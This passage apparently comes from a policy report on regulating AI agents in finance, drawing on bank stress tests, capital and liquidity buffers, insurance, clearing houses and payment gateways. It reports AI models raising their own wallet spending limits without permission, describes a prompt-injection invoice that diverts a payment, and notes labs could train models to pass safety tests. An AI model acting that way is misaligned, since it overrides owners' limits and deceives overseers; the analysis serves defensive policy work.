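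Test results also go out of date quickly. In the version of Hansen and Lee's experiment where every trader had useful information, Claude 3.5 fully followed its private signals in 37% of decisions, while the later Claude 3.7 did so in 71%. If a developer replaces a model every two months, the results of an annual test apply to the current model for only two months of the year. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) discusses permanent facilities that would keep testing agents on new scenarios. A cheaper compromise would be to run a short set of tests before each major update and the full exercise once a year.

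Publishing a scenario in advance can create a new weakness. If firms know that next year's test will be an outage at provider A, many of them will arrange to switch to provider B, and an outage at B will become more dangerous. Developers could also train their models on the scenario, so passing would be little evidence that the models could handle other shocks. The supervisor could announce the type and severity of the shock but keep the details secret and change them each year. Firms would object that they can't challenge a test they haven't seen, which would be a reasonable objection if failing were expensive.

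### Working back from the failure

A reverse stress test avoids some of these problems because nobody has to predict the shock. In the hospital example, the distributors can't fill all the orders in the first week if the total exceeds 1,500 pallets. The 100 agents usually order 10 pallets each, so there is a shortage if 26 of them order 30 instead, whether they are reacting to a false notice, a faulty update or an attack. The supervisor learns that a fault in any model behind more than 25 of the agents could empty the warehouses, and that the distributors need a rule for sharing limited stock.

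*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) similarly feeds the measured decisions of language models into a simulated market and finds the number of agents at which their similarity causes a crash. It also cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were so similar that they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

But a reverse test still requires forecasts later, because a large system can break in many ways and a supervisor with a limited budget has to judge which are likely enough to be worth preventing. The search can also find only failures that the simulation allows. The simulation will exaggerate the danger if it leaves out any lending of fluid between hospitals, and it will miss part of the harm if it leaves out another product that depends on the same warehouses. The threshold of 26 agents holds only if they triple their orders, which the next model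 update might change. Because the result amounts to instructions for causing a shortage, the supervisor would have to guard it at least as carefully as the dependency map.

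## What could stand in for capital and liquidity buffers

When a bank fails a stress test, its supervisor can order it to raise capital or hold more cash. Either remedy helps against many different shocks, so the supervisor doesn't need to predict the next one. No safeguard for AI agents is as general, because money can pay for only some of the harm they do. For the rest, a supervisor would have to require limits on what agents can do, or spare capacity to keep operating without them.

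### How capital absorbs a loss

Take a small bank with this balance sheet, in millions of pounds:

| What the bank owns | £m | Where the money came from | £m |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Loans | 100 | Household deposits | 92 |
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Company deposits | 10 |
| | | Capital | 8 |
| Total | 110 | Total | 110 |

Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not cash in a vault. If borrowers fail to repay £5 million, the bank owns £105 million and still owes its depositors £102 million, so capital falls to £3 million and the owners bear the whole loss. If the loss is £10 million, the bank owns £100 million, and depositors or their insurer are £2 million short.

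To decide how much capital a bank needs, regulators start from the expected loss on a loan, which is the probability of default × the loss given default × the exposure (the amount owed at default). Suppose a bank has made 1,000 mortgage loans of £100,000 each. In an average year 2% of borrowers default, and the bank loses 40% of what each of them owes. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × £100,000, or £800 per loan and £800,000 in total. The bank charges enough interest to cover that.

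Banks hold capital for years that are far worse than average. Borrowers share an economy, so the Basel formula for mortgages assumes a correlation of 0.15 between their finances. With that correlation, about 17.6% of borrowers default in the worst year of a thousand, compared with about 3.5% if defaults were independent. The 17.6% default rate costs the bank £7.05 million. Interest covers £0.8 million and capital covers the other £6.25 million, so the bank survives with £1.75 million of capital left.

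### Expected harm from an agent

Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to agents. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action × its severity × its blast radius. The probability is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance that any one step is harmful and T is the number of steps.

If h is 0.0001, an agent has about a 1% chance of taking at least one harmful action over 100 steps and a 9.5% chance over 1,000. The probability grows slightly more slowly than the number of steps because some runs contain more than one harmful action. The formula treats the steps as independent and equally risky, although an early mistake can easily mislead an agent later in the task.

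Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share of it that cannot be repaired. If a firm has an 80% chance of noticing a mistake in time and then a 75% chance of fixing it, it repairs 60% of the harm on average, leaving 40%. If a payments agent reaches 200 accounts and each harmful action costs £50 per account, expected harm over 1,000 steps is 0.095 × (£50 × 0.4) × 200, or about £380.

An agent's blast radius should include permissions that it has but normally never needs, because an attacker could use them. Bank regulators treat unused credit lines in a similar way. They count part of those lines as exposure because a company in trouble often draws on them just before it defaults.

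Multiplying three averages gives the correct average harm only if the factors are unrelated, and a single attack can worsen all of them. An attacker who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence so that the firm repairs less of the damage, and reaches more accounts. Suppose each factor is 1 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the tenth, when an attack occurs. Each factor averages 1.9, and 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9 is about 6.9. The true average harm is 100.9, because the product on the attack day is 1,000.

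Nagaraj and Lee find a smaller gap in a simulation of customer-service agents, which uses invented settings and includes attacks in 3% of sessions. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. One session in a thousand costs more than $373,000, and 98% of the worst 1% of sessions involve an attack. A firm that budgeted from averages would set aside less than half of what it needed to cover expected losses alone.

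### Whether capital has an equivalent

Banks hold capital against this kind of extreme loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents can have no equivalent, because the harms can't be measured in a common unit, some harm can't be undone, and containment measures can't replace one another. These measures limit what an agent can do or damage, and include permissions, human review, roll-back, rate limits and shutdown. Their argument is much stronger for injuries and leaked secrets than for lost money.

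These harms are hard to measure in one unit, because a single session might leak a customer's records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between them and would set a separate limit for each. But courts routinely put a price on injuries and privacy breaches, and the Basel rules already require banks to hold capital against lawsuits, fraud and system failures. These prices are rough, but a reserve based on them can still compensate people who are harmed. Separate limits also require a value judgement, since someone has to decide how many leaked records are acceptable. A better argument for separate limits is that some acts shouldn't be allowed at any price, and a regulator that only charges for them lets any firm that is rich enough go ahead.

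Controls on AI agents mostly can't replace one another. £1 of capital covers £1 of loss wherever it arises, but spare reviewers can't restore a deleted database, and a good backup can't retrieve a medical history that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Adding more of the same control also brings diminishing gains. In the simulation, an extra unit of human review cuts the loss in a one-in-a-hundred session by $4,056 at first, but by only $589 once there is already plenty of review.

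Bank regulation has a milder version of this problem, because a bank with ample capital can still run out of cash. Regulators therefore set separate requirements for capital and liquidity, and a supervisor of agents could also set several minimums. A firm could still move its budget from one control to another before an incident, but not during one.

The most serious difficulty is that some harm can't be undone. But capital doesn't reverse a loan default either. It only makes the bank's owners bear the loss instead of its depositors. This works because money fully compensates someone who has lost money. It doesn't compensate someone who has died, and it only partly compensates a patient whose records are public. The usefulness of a reserve therefore depends on whether payment would make the victim whole. One of Nagaraj and Lee's main examples of irreversible harm is an outgoing payment that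 nobody can recall, with a median size of $80,000. A firm with $80,000 in reserve could repay a customer who lost that amount in full.

For harm that money can't repair, they conclude that a firm has to make the act impossible, for example by never giving the agent the permission it would need. They prove that no amount of review or roll-back can replace this, but the proof rests on the assumption that reviewers can't intercept an irreversible act. Sometimes reviewers can, as when a person who approves each transfer before it leaves stops a bad one.

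In the simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they look at. When review is the only safeguard, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still end in an irreversible loss, which is 660 a year for a firm that runs a million sessions a year. The conclusion therefore holds for busy agents even without the assumption. An agent that attempts only ten irreversible acts a year is different, because someone has time to check each one properly.

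### Bonds, escrow and insurance

When the harm is lost money, ordinary financial tools should work, at least for one firm at a time. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller's agent delivers. Escrow is cheap and covers non-delivery, but if the agent leaks the buyer's data while doing the job, the account holds no extra money to compensate the buyer.

One possible buffer is a bond, which the agent's owner deposits in advance and forfeits if the agent causes a loss. ERC-8004, a draft standard from 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, allows for a variant in which checkers re-run an agent's work and stake their own money. But an agent can take on commitments very quickly. A £5,000 bond fully covers one £5,000 job, but an agent might accept 50 such jobs in an hour. The bond would have to grow with the agent's open commitments, as margin does at a clearing house.

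A compulsory reserve is closest to bank capital, since a firm would have to keep some of its own money available for losses its agents cause. The firm could also cap those losses by giving each agent a prepaid wallet, but the cap is useful only if the agent can't change it. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on wallets from Circle, a cryptocurrency company, without human permission.

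Insurance lets firms share a reserve. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems carry liability insurance, with payouts of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. The European Commission's later draft law on AI liability did not require insurance, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Sharing a reserve saves money only if firms' losses come at different times. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single agent needs $2,245 to cover its recoverable money losses in 99 cases out of 100. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, $153 each is enough. If the 256 agents share a model, they need $782 each. An insurer that assumed the agents sharing a model were independent would collect about a fifth of what it needed.

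Insurers also worry about AI failures that affect many customers at once. An insurer can cope with one large claim, but ten thousand claims from one faulty update could bankrupt it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends learning from nuclear power. The operator of an American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, and a similar arrangement could make AI developers watch one another. It would work less well if the developers' systems all had the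 same fault, because each developer would have to help pay for the others' losses while covering its own.

Some losses would be too large for any pool to cover. Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money. This works only if a smaller accident happens first.

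### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta keeps the word "buffer" but drops the money. The proposal would impose stricter safeguards on laboratories' internal systems as three metrics get worse:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It equals C × A × R, where C is the computing used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector.
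- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** add up the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours count in full only if the tester is independent and has full access to the model, so the formula is the sum of hours × independence × access.
- **The Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when someone tries to trick it or gives it long, unfamiliar tasks.

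Mehta's worked example is an invented Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. About 400 researchers use it inside a laboratory, and it can write to a system that feeds code into the laboratory's products. Multiplying the training operations by the model's autonomy (about 0.70) and reach (about 0.15) gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so the plausible ranges for autonomy and reach are wide. Mehta uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty, which gives the laboratory a good reason to disclose more.

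The red-team hours look like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours of testing, and Model X has had fewer. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The laboratory therefore has to isolate the model from most of the network, suspend its access to the code system until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and pay for an outside evaluation. To reach 1,000 hours, the laboratory needs 412 more from independent testers with full access, or about 1,370 more from its own team.

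These metrics work like risk weights, which determine how much capital a loan requires, but they don't absorb losses. If Model X corrupts a product, the 588 hours of testing won't pay for the damage, although the isolation might limit it. Scoring autonomy relative to the leading system is also awkward. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's autonomy score falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its Compute-at-Risk halves, even though Model X hasn't changed.

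Mehta would tighten the buffers when the whole sector is advancing quickly. Bank regulators have a countercyclical buffer, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which they set partly by how far lending relative to GDP has risen above its long-run trend. For AI, Mehta would use a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on recent growth in total Compute-at-Risk at the most important laboratories, measured over weeks or a few quarters. The index also includes progress on standard tests of agents and any models that cross a danger threshold declared in advance, because the main input, like the Basel score for banks, can fail to reflect an increase that every laboratory shares. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide against tightening. A model that crossed a danger threshold could trigger stricter controls at once.

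A bigger difference from banking is when the buffer comes down. Bank regulators cut it when losses arrive, so that banks can absorb them and keep lending, as the Bank of England did in March 2020. Mehta's buffers relax when progress slows. Harm caused by a laboratory's agents would be no reason to loosen its controls, so the index serves more to limit the speed of development than to absorb losses.

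Laboratories would also have a reason to game the metrics, as banks do with risk weights. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and some chose assumptions that lowered the result. Basel limits this with an output floor, under which a bank's figure for risk-weighted assets can't be below 72.5% of the figure from the regulator's standard method. If the standard method gives £100 million and the bank's model gives £50 million, the bank has to use £72.5 million.

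Mehta proposes three such safeguards. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to score autonomy and reach, laboratories would publish the standard result next to their own, and outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting. If Model X's laboratory scored the model's autonomy at 0.40 and its reach at 0.08, the laboratory's figure would be 0.96 × 10²⁵. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure of 3.15 × 10²⁵, it would have to use at least 2.28 × 10²⁵.

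The floor is only as reliable as the standard method. An auditor can check a bank's accounts because its assets must equal its debts plus its capital, but Mehta acknowledges that no such identity exists for what a model can do. The robustness score may be the easiest to game, because a laboratory could train its model to pass the tests, much as a bank can prepare for a published stress-test scenario. Changing the tests often could make this harder, but it would also make scores hard to compare from year to year.

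### Cash for a bank run

Capital doesn't help a bank whose depositors all want their money today. The Basel rules therefore also require a liquidity buffer, enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Banks must assume that 5% of stable household deposits and 40% of many uninsured company deposits will be withdrawn in that time. The small bank would lose £8.6 million, made up of £4.6 million of household deposits and £4 million of company deposits, and it passes because it has £10 million.

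The 30 days are meant to give the bank and its supervisor time to act, but that already looks optimistic. On 9 March 2023, human customers using phones withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning.

In a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) warned that agents could be faster still. An agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move its owner's money immediately. According to Charles, Barr spoke of "runs that unfold in minutes", too quickly for banks to manage their cash as usual or for regulators to intervene. In the example, if agents managed an eighth of household deposits and moved them all at the same time, £11.5 million would leave and the bank would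 run out of cash that day.

Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Barr's warning covers legitimate agents as well as rogue ones. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that large banks have also found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and couldn't confirm that the customers had agreed. Barr called for strict authentication and explicit consent for specific actions. These measures would keep out impostors, but they wouldn't slow a run by agents whose owners had told them to look after the money.

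*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that experts doubt an agent will soon sweep consumers' deposits out of banks, because of technical hurdles and because depositors rarely bother to move their money. The second reason may not last, since people can use agents to do things they wouldn't bother to do themselves. Deposit insurance would make some agents less likely to withdraw money from a troubled bank, because an insured customer loses little if the bank fails, but it wouldn't stop them from moving deposits to get a better interest rate.

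Regulators could start by assuming larger withdrawals from accounts that agents manage. If agents managed £20 million of the small bank's deposits and the assumed outflow on that money rose from 5% to 40%, the bank would need another £7 million of cash. If cash earned 2 percentage points less than loans, holding the extra £7 million would cost the bank £140,000 a year. But the bank would first have to find out which accounts agents manage.

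### Spare capacity for working without agents

Any firm that relies on agents can run short of people or computing if it suddenly has to do the agents' work another way. It can prepare by keeping spare human reviewers, a fallback model from another provider, or staff who can do the work by hand.

Suppose an insurer's agents handle 2,000 claims a day and pass 200 of them to people. One reviewer can check 40 a day, so the insurer employs five. Then a model update turns out to be unreliable, and the insurer wants people to check half of all claims, or 1,000 a day, which would take 25 reviewers. Keeping 20 spare reviewers at £45,000 each would cost £900,000 a year, less the value of any other work they did while spare. With only ten spare, the team could check 600 claims a day, and after five days 2,000 claims would be waiting.

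Handling a claim by hand takes longer. If one person can do ten a day, replacing the agents completely would take 200 people and £9 million a year, and there would be little point in having agents. But if only a tenth of claims are urgent, 20 people could handle those. The 20 spare reviewers could do this work, because during a complete outage there are no agent decisions to review.

With invented costs, the insurer's options look like this:

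| Reserve | Cost per year | What it covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Fallback model with reserved capacity and regular tests | £300,000 | An outage or faulty update at the main provider | False data, a broken shared tool, or a weakness in both models |
| 20 spare reviewers | £900,000 | Decisions the insurer no longer trusts | An outage, or errors that reviewers can't recognise |
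| Practice for those reviewers in handling claims by hand | £50,000 | Urgent claims when no model is available | The other 1,800 claims a day |

The fallback model is the cheapest way to keep everything running, and the insurer could switch to it within minutes. It offers less protection if the two models share weaknesses, and Mehta's example of one class of jailbreak working at two laboratories suggests they might. The practice days look like the best value, as long as the insurer is already paying for the spare reviewers. Without practice, people forget how to do the work, and after five years of using agents, a firm may have no staff who ever learned it.

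A supervisor would also have to check for double counting, as it would with banks that all rely on the same backup provider. If ten insurers each count on the same 20 spare reviewers from one staffing agency, they will have only 20 reviewers between them for a problem that needs 200.

Finally, a firm has to be allowed to use its reserve. The economist Charles Goodhart compared badly designed liquidity rules to a by-law requiring one taxi to wait at the station at all times. A traveller who arrives late at night finds a single taxi, but the driver has to refuse the fare. Similarly, if the insurer had to keep 20 reviewers spare at all times, it could not use them during an incident. The supervisor should let the insurer fall below the minimum during an incident and set a date by which it must rebuild the reserve.

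## Central clearing and mandatory intermediaries for agent transactions

Firms need smaller reserves if they owe each other less. Derivatives traders reduce what they owe by using a type of clearing house called a central counterparty. Some researchers and companies want AI agents to deal through an intermediary too, but most have in mind a checkpoint, which is simpler and cheaper than a central counterparty.

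### How a clearing house handles a trade

Take a trade in which bank A agrees to buy a bond from bank B in three months for £100. The clearing house does five things:

1. It replaces the contract with two new ones, in which it sells the bond to A and buys it from B, both for £100. A no longer depends on B.
2. It nets each member's trades, which means adding up the member's gains and debts and dealing only with the difference.
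3. It takes a deposit called initial margin from both banks, say £5 each, to cover price changes while it replaces a failed member's trades.
4. Every day it collects variation margin from whoever is losing and passes it to whoever is gaining. If the bond's price rises to £103, B pays £3 and A receives it, so a large debt can't build up unnoticed.
5. It collects a contribution from every member to a default fund, for losses larger than a failed member's margin.

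Now B fails, and the price rises by another £9 before the clearing house can buy the bond elsewhere. The clearing house covers the £9 in a fixed order. It takes the first £5 from B's margin and the next, say, £1 from B's contribution to the default fund. It then uses £1 of its own capital and takes the last £2 from the other members' contributions. A still gets its bond for £100.

Central clearing worked well when Lehman failed. The London clearing house LCH.Clearnet closed out interest-rate contracts with a face value of $9 trillion without using up Lehman's margin. It worked less well at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018, when one Norwegian power trader's default left a loss of €114 million beyond the trader's own money. Nasdaq paid €7 million of that and the other members paid €107 million.

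Netting helps most when debts run in a circle. Suppose bank A owes bank B £10, B owes bank C £10 and C owes A £10. No two of them owe each other money, so no pair can cancel its debts. If A fails, B doesn't receive its £10 but still has to pay C. If all three debts go through a clearing house, each bank owes it £10 and is owed £10 by it, so the debts cancel and A's failure costs the others nothing.

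### Why governments made clearing compulsory

Before 2008, banks traded most derivatives privately with one another, so nobody knew the full extent of the debts when Lehman and AIG got into trouble. AIG also had to post little margin to many of its customers until its credit rating fell. In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that all standard derivatives should go through central counterparties by the end of 2012.

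The agreement covers only standard contracts because a clearing house needs both a daily price to set margin and other traders willing to take over a failed member's positions. Banks may still write non-standard contracts privately, but they must hold more capital against them.

Clearing only some products can increase the losses from a default, as Darrell Duffie and Haoxiang Zhu showed in 2011. Suppose bank A owes bank B £10 on credit default swaps and B owes A £10 on interest-rate swaps. If either bank fails, the debts cancel. But if a clearing house takes over only the credit default swaps, A owes the clearing house £10, the clearing house owes B £10, and B still owes A £10. Now B's failure would cost A £10, and A's failure would cost the clearing house £10.

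In their simplest model, N dealers trade K equally risky and unrelated products. Clearing one product reduces average exposure only if K is less than N²/(4(N − 1)), which requires at least seven dealers for two products and at least 15 for four. Splitting the same product among several clearing houses also reduces the benefit, so netting works best with one large clearing house.

### What an intermediary could do for agents

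An intermediary between agents could do six separate jobs. Most of them don't need a central counterparty and could be done by a gateway, a service that transactions must pass through and that can check or stop them without becoming a party to them.

| Job | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity and authority | Confirm that a bakery owns the agent and lets it spend up to £1,000 | Gateway |
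| Hold payment until delivery | Keep the buyer's money until the goods arrive | Gateway |
| Record | Log who bought what from whom | Gateway |
| Refuse or pause | Stop a payment to an unknown account | Gateway |
| Net | Cancel debts that run in a circle | Clearing house |
| Guarantee performance | Pay the buyer if the seller fails | Central counterparty, or an insurer |

Netting is a borderline case. A payment system can offset members' debts against each other at the end of the day without guaranteeing them. But if one member then can't pay, the operator may have to recalculate what everyone else owes, and firms that expected money may have to pay instead. A central counterparty avoids this because it has its own contract with each member.

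### Two designs for agent markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They mainly want to control permeability, the extent to which trouble inside the sandbox can affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. They expect that, without deliberate effort, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge.

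Tomašev and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money only at controlled points, perhaps with human oversight. If exchanges were limited to £1 million a day, a crash among agents couldn't drain £50 million from bank accounts in an afternoon. But the agents' owners would still be poorer, and the limit would give everyone a reason to exchange their currency before others did. The researchers accept that the separation can only be partial, because a sealed market would be useless.

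They also make a good argument for requiring every firm to use a gateway. No single firm controls how permeable the market is. If 99 firms send their agents through a gateway and one connects its agents directly to its bank account, problems can still spread out of the market through that firm.

A second paper with the same lead author, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes a more detailed market design. It addresses the risk that many limited agents could together acquire general abilities that none of them has alone. Each agent, including any created by another agent, would need a cryptographic identifier tied to its legal owner before it could trade. It would register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the services and data it could use. It would reach the outside world only through vetted gateways, and a person would check actions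 such as payments before they took effect.

A smart contract, a program that pays automatically when certain conditions hold, would withhold payment if the work failed its checks. An AI judge would assess work that a simple program can't. Agents doing high-stakes jobs would also post a bond, and an independent AI overseer would decide whether they had to forfeit it. The design includes circuit breakers and insurance, but it is a gateway rather than a clearing house because it has no netting.

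Human checks are the weakest part. At one minute per payment, a person could approve 480 in an eight-hour day, so a gateway handling a million payments a day would need about 2,100 reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that high volumes could make human checks infeasible and that AI judges would need protection from manipulation. If the judge ran on the same model as the seller's agent, one hidden instruction might work on both.

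### Protocols and banks that already act as gateways

Payment and technology companies have meanwhile built parts of a gateway:

- **Agent Pay** (Mastercard, April 2025) replaces the card number with a token that only a registered agent can use.
- **x402** (Coinbase, May 2025) lets an agent pay for a web service in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that normally keep a fixed value in dollars.
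- **Agent Payments Protocol** (Google, September 2025) records the owner's instructions in a signed "mandate", such as permission to buy a mixer for up to £1,000.
- **Agentic Commerce Protocol** (OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025) limits a payment token to one shop and one amount.
- **Trusted Agent Protocol** (Visa, October 2025) has agents sign their requests, so a shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot.
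- **Universal Commerce Protocol** (Google, January 2026) covers a whole purchase, from finding the product to support after the sale.

Bankers at a conference in November 2026 discussed the problem that a bank may be able to see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate would show what the shopper authorised, but not whether the agent chose well, since buying a non-existent mixer from a fraudster for £900 would also fit the instructions.

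These protocols leave netting and guarantees to the payment system underneath. Card networks such as Visa net what their member banks owe one another and cover the loss if a member can't pay. An agent that pays by card therefore already benefits from something like a central counterparty, and its owner can often get a refund if the goods don't arrive. Stablecoin payments are usually final, so a buyer who uses x402 has more need for escrow.

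Banks are the strictest gatekeepers so far. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted that some financial institutions had restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, as Business Quarter reports. In the United States, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restrict them. Most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money.

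According to Mills, the agents that worry these banks usually have the customer's permission and password, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. A bank often can't tell whether the customer directed an agent's actions, so blocking every agent it detects is understandable. But blocking gives developers a reason to make their agents imitate human customers more closely. Banks would probably learn more by offering agents an official channel with a low spending limit.

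British regulators are moving towards rules for such channels. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms whose agents start transactions or move money must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. A gateway that held buyers' money might well need authorisation too.

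### Who pays for the missing mixer

Suppose a bakery lets an agent make purchases of up to £1,000, and the agent orders a £900 mixer from a genuine supplier. A fraudster emails the agent an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, a trick called prompt injection. The agent transfers the £900 to the fraudster, and the supplier doesn't send the mixer because it hasn't been paid.

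RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* works through a similar case and finds two routes to a refund under British law, neither certain. If the payment was unauthorised, the bakery's bank has to return the money. But the bakery gave its agent permission in advance, so the bank can argue that the bakery authorised the payment. The other route is a 2024 scheme for people and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money. Its rules refer to a fraudster who deceives "a consumer" and don't make clear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. If it does, the bakery's bank may deduct up to £100 from the refund and split the cost of the rest with the bank that received the payment.

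Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier sends an AI agent a £900 invoice for a mixer. A payment gateway could compare the invoice with the supplier's registered bank details and refuse the payment. If the fraudster had instead registered as a seller, the gateway could hold the £900 and return it when no mixer arrived. But if a dishonest seller sent a broken mixer, a gateway that checked only the delivery record would release the money. To protect the buyer in that case, the gateway would have to guarantee the purchase, perhaps using a £500 bond from the seller.

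| What happens | Bakery loses | Banks lose | Gateway loses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct payment, neither refund applies | £900 | £0 | – |
| Direct payment, which the law treats as unauthorised | £0 | £900 | – |
| Direct payment, scam scheme applies with the full deduction | £100 | £800 | – |
| Gateway refuses the payment, or holds it until delivery and no mixer arrives | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Gateway releases payment for a broken mixer | £900 | £0 | £0 |
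| The same, but the gateway guarantees the purchase | £0 | £0 | £400 |

In the last case, the gateway would have to recover its £400 through fees, so honest users would pay for the loss. The company that supplied the agent loses nothing in any row unless the bakery can claim against it. The supplier therefore has little financial reason to make its agent harder to fool, and a gateway changes this only if its rules make suppliers share the loss.

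### Why most agent exchanges can't be cleared

A clearing house can guarantee the bond trade because one £100 is as good as another and it can buy the same bond elsewhere. Much of what agents exchange has neither property. If agent A owes B a market report, B owes C some code and C owes A access to a database, the three debts form a circle, but nobody can cancel them against each other because each party wants the particular thing it ordered.

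Margin is also hard to set for agent transactions, because clearing houses base it on past price movements. If an agent pays £20 for a translation and gives the translator access to 5,000 customer records, a deposit based on the price would cover only £20. A leak that cost £10 per customer would cost £50,000, and there would be no price history from which to predict it. If an agent buys faulty code, it may not find the fault until months after the clearing house has returned the seller's margin.

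Some agent transactions would suit a clearing house. Computing time is fairly standard and has a market price, so agents could clear contracts to buy it months ahead. Netting could also help with chains of small debts. Tomašev and colleagues imagine an agent that uses three others to finish a job, with credit for the result passing back along the chain. If thousands of such chains crossed, many of the debts would cancel out. But if agents pay for everything immediately, they have no debts to net, and prepayment is easier to arrange than a central counterparty.

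### Whether to make a gateway compulsory

The best argument for a compulsory gateway is that it would let a supervisor see purchases as they happen, and so detect links between buyers and sellers that last five minutes and never appear in a quarterly report. However, a payment gateway would record only exchanges that involve payment, so it would have missed the messages between OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack.

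A gateway is also a new common exposure. Suppose 500 firms each have their own payment connection, which fails independently on one day in 100. On an average day, five firms can't pay. A shared gateway that fails on one day in 1,000 would reduce the average to half a firm, but about once every three years all 500 would lose the ability to pay on the same day. An attacker who took control of the gateway could do more harm than an outage by approving false payments for every firm. A supervisor would have to treat the gateway as systemically important from the day it became compulsory.

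Its owner would also have a lot of power over prices and competitors. In 2025, Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, agreed to pay JPMorgan for customers' data. A bank that offers its own agent has a commercial reason to keep rivals' agents out, in addition to any security reason, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason is behind a refusal. *Distributional AGI Safety* also warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central infrastructure and use its controls for their own ends.

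Users may also try to avoid the gateway. If it charges 2%, the bakery pays a fee of £18 on its £900 mixer. If the bakery expects to lose only 0.5%, or £4.50, to fraud when it pays the seller directly, it expects to save £13.50 by avoiding the gateway, even if the fraud also costs other people money. An agent can make this comparison for every purchase, which few human buyers would bother to do.

The G20's treatment of derivatives suggests a compromise. Regulators could require a gateway only for transactions that are large or hard to reverse, and let agents make other deals directly if their owners hold a bigger reserve. They could also approve several gateways and require each to accept the others' identity records, so that users could switch during an outage or after a price rise. Splitting transactions among several clearing houses would lose some of the benefit of netting, but this drawback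 does not apply to gateways that only check, hold and record transactions.

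## Supervision at machine speed

A gateway that records every purchase as it happens is of little use to a supervisor who reads the records once a quarter. Much of bank supervision follows a similar schedule. Banks file many of their reports every three months, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee meets about as often. An agent that acts once every five seconds takes about 1.6 million actions between quarterly reports.

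Bank supervisors work faster in a crisis. They have often dealt with a failing bank over a weekend, while branches and markets were closed, and announced a rescue or sale before Monday morning. AI agents keep running on weekends, so their supervisors might have minutes to act rather than two days.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

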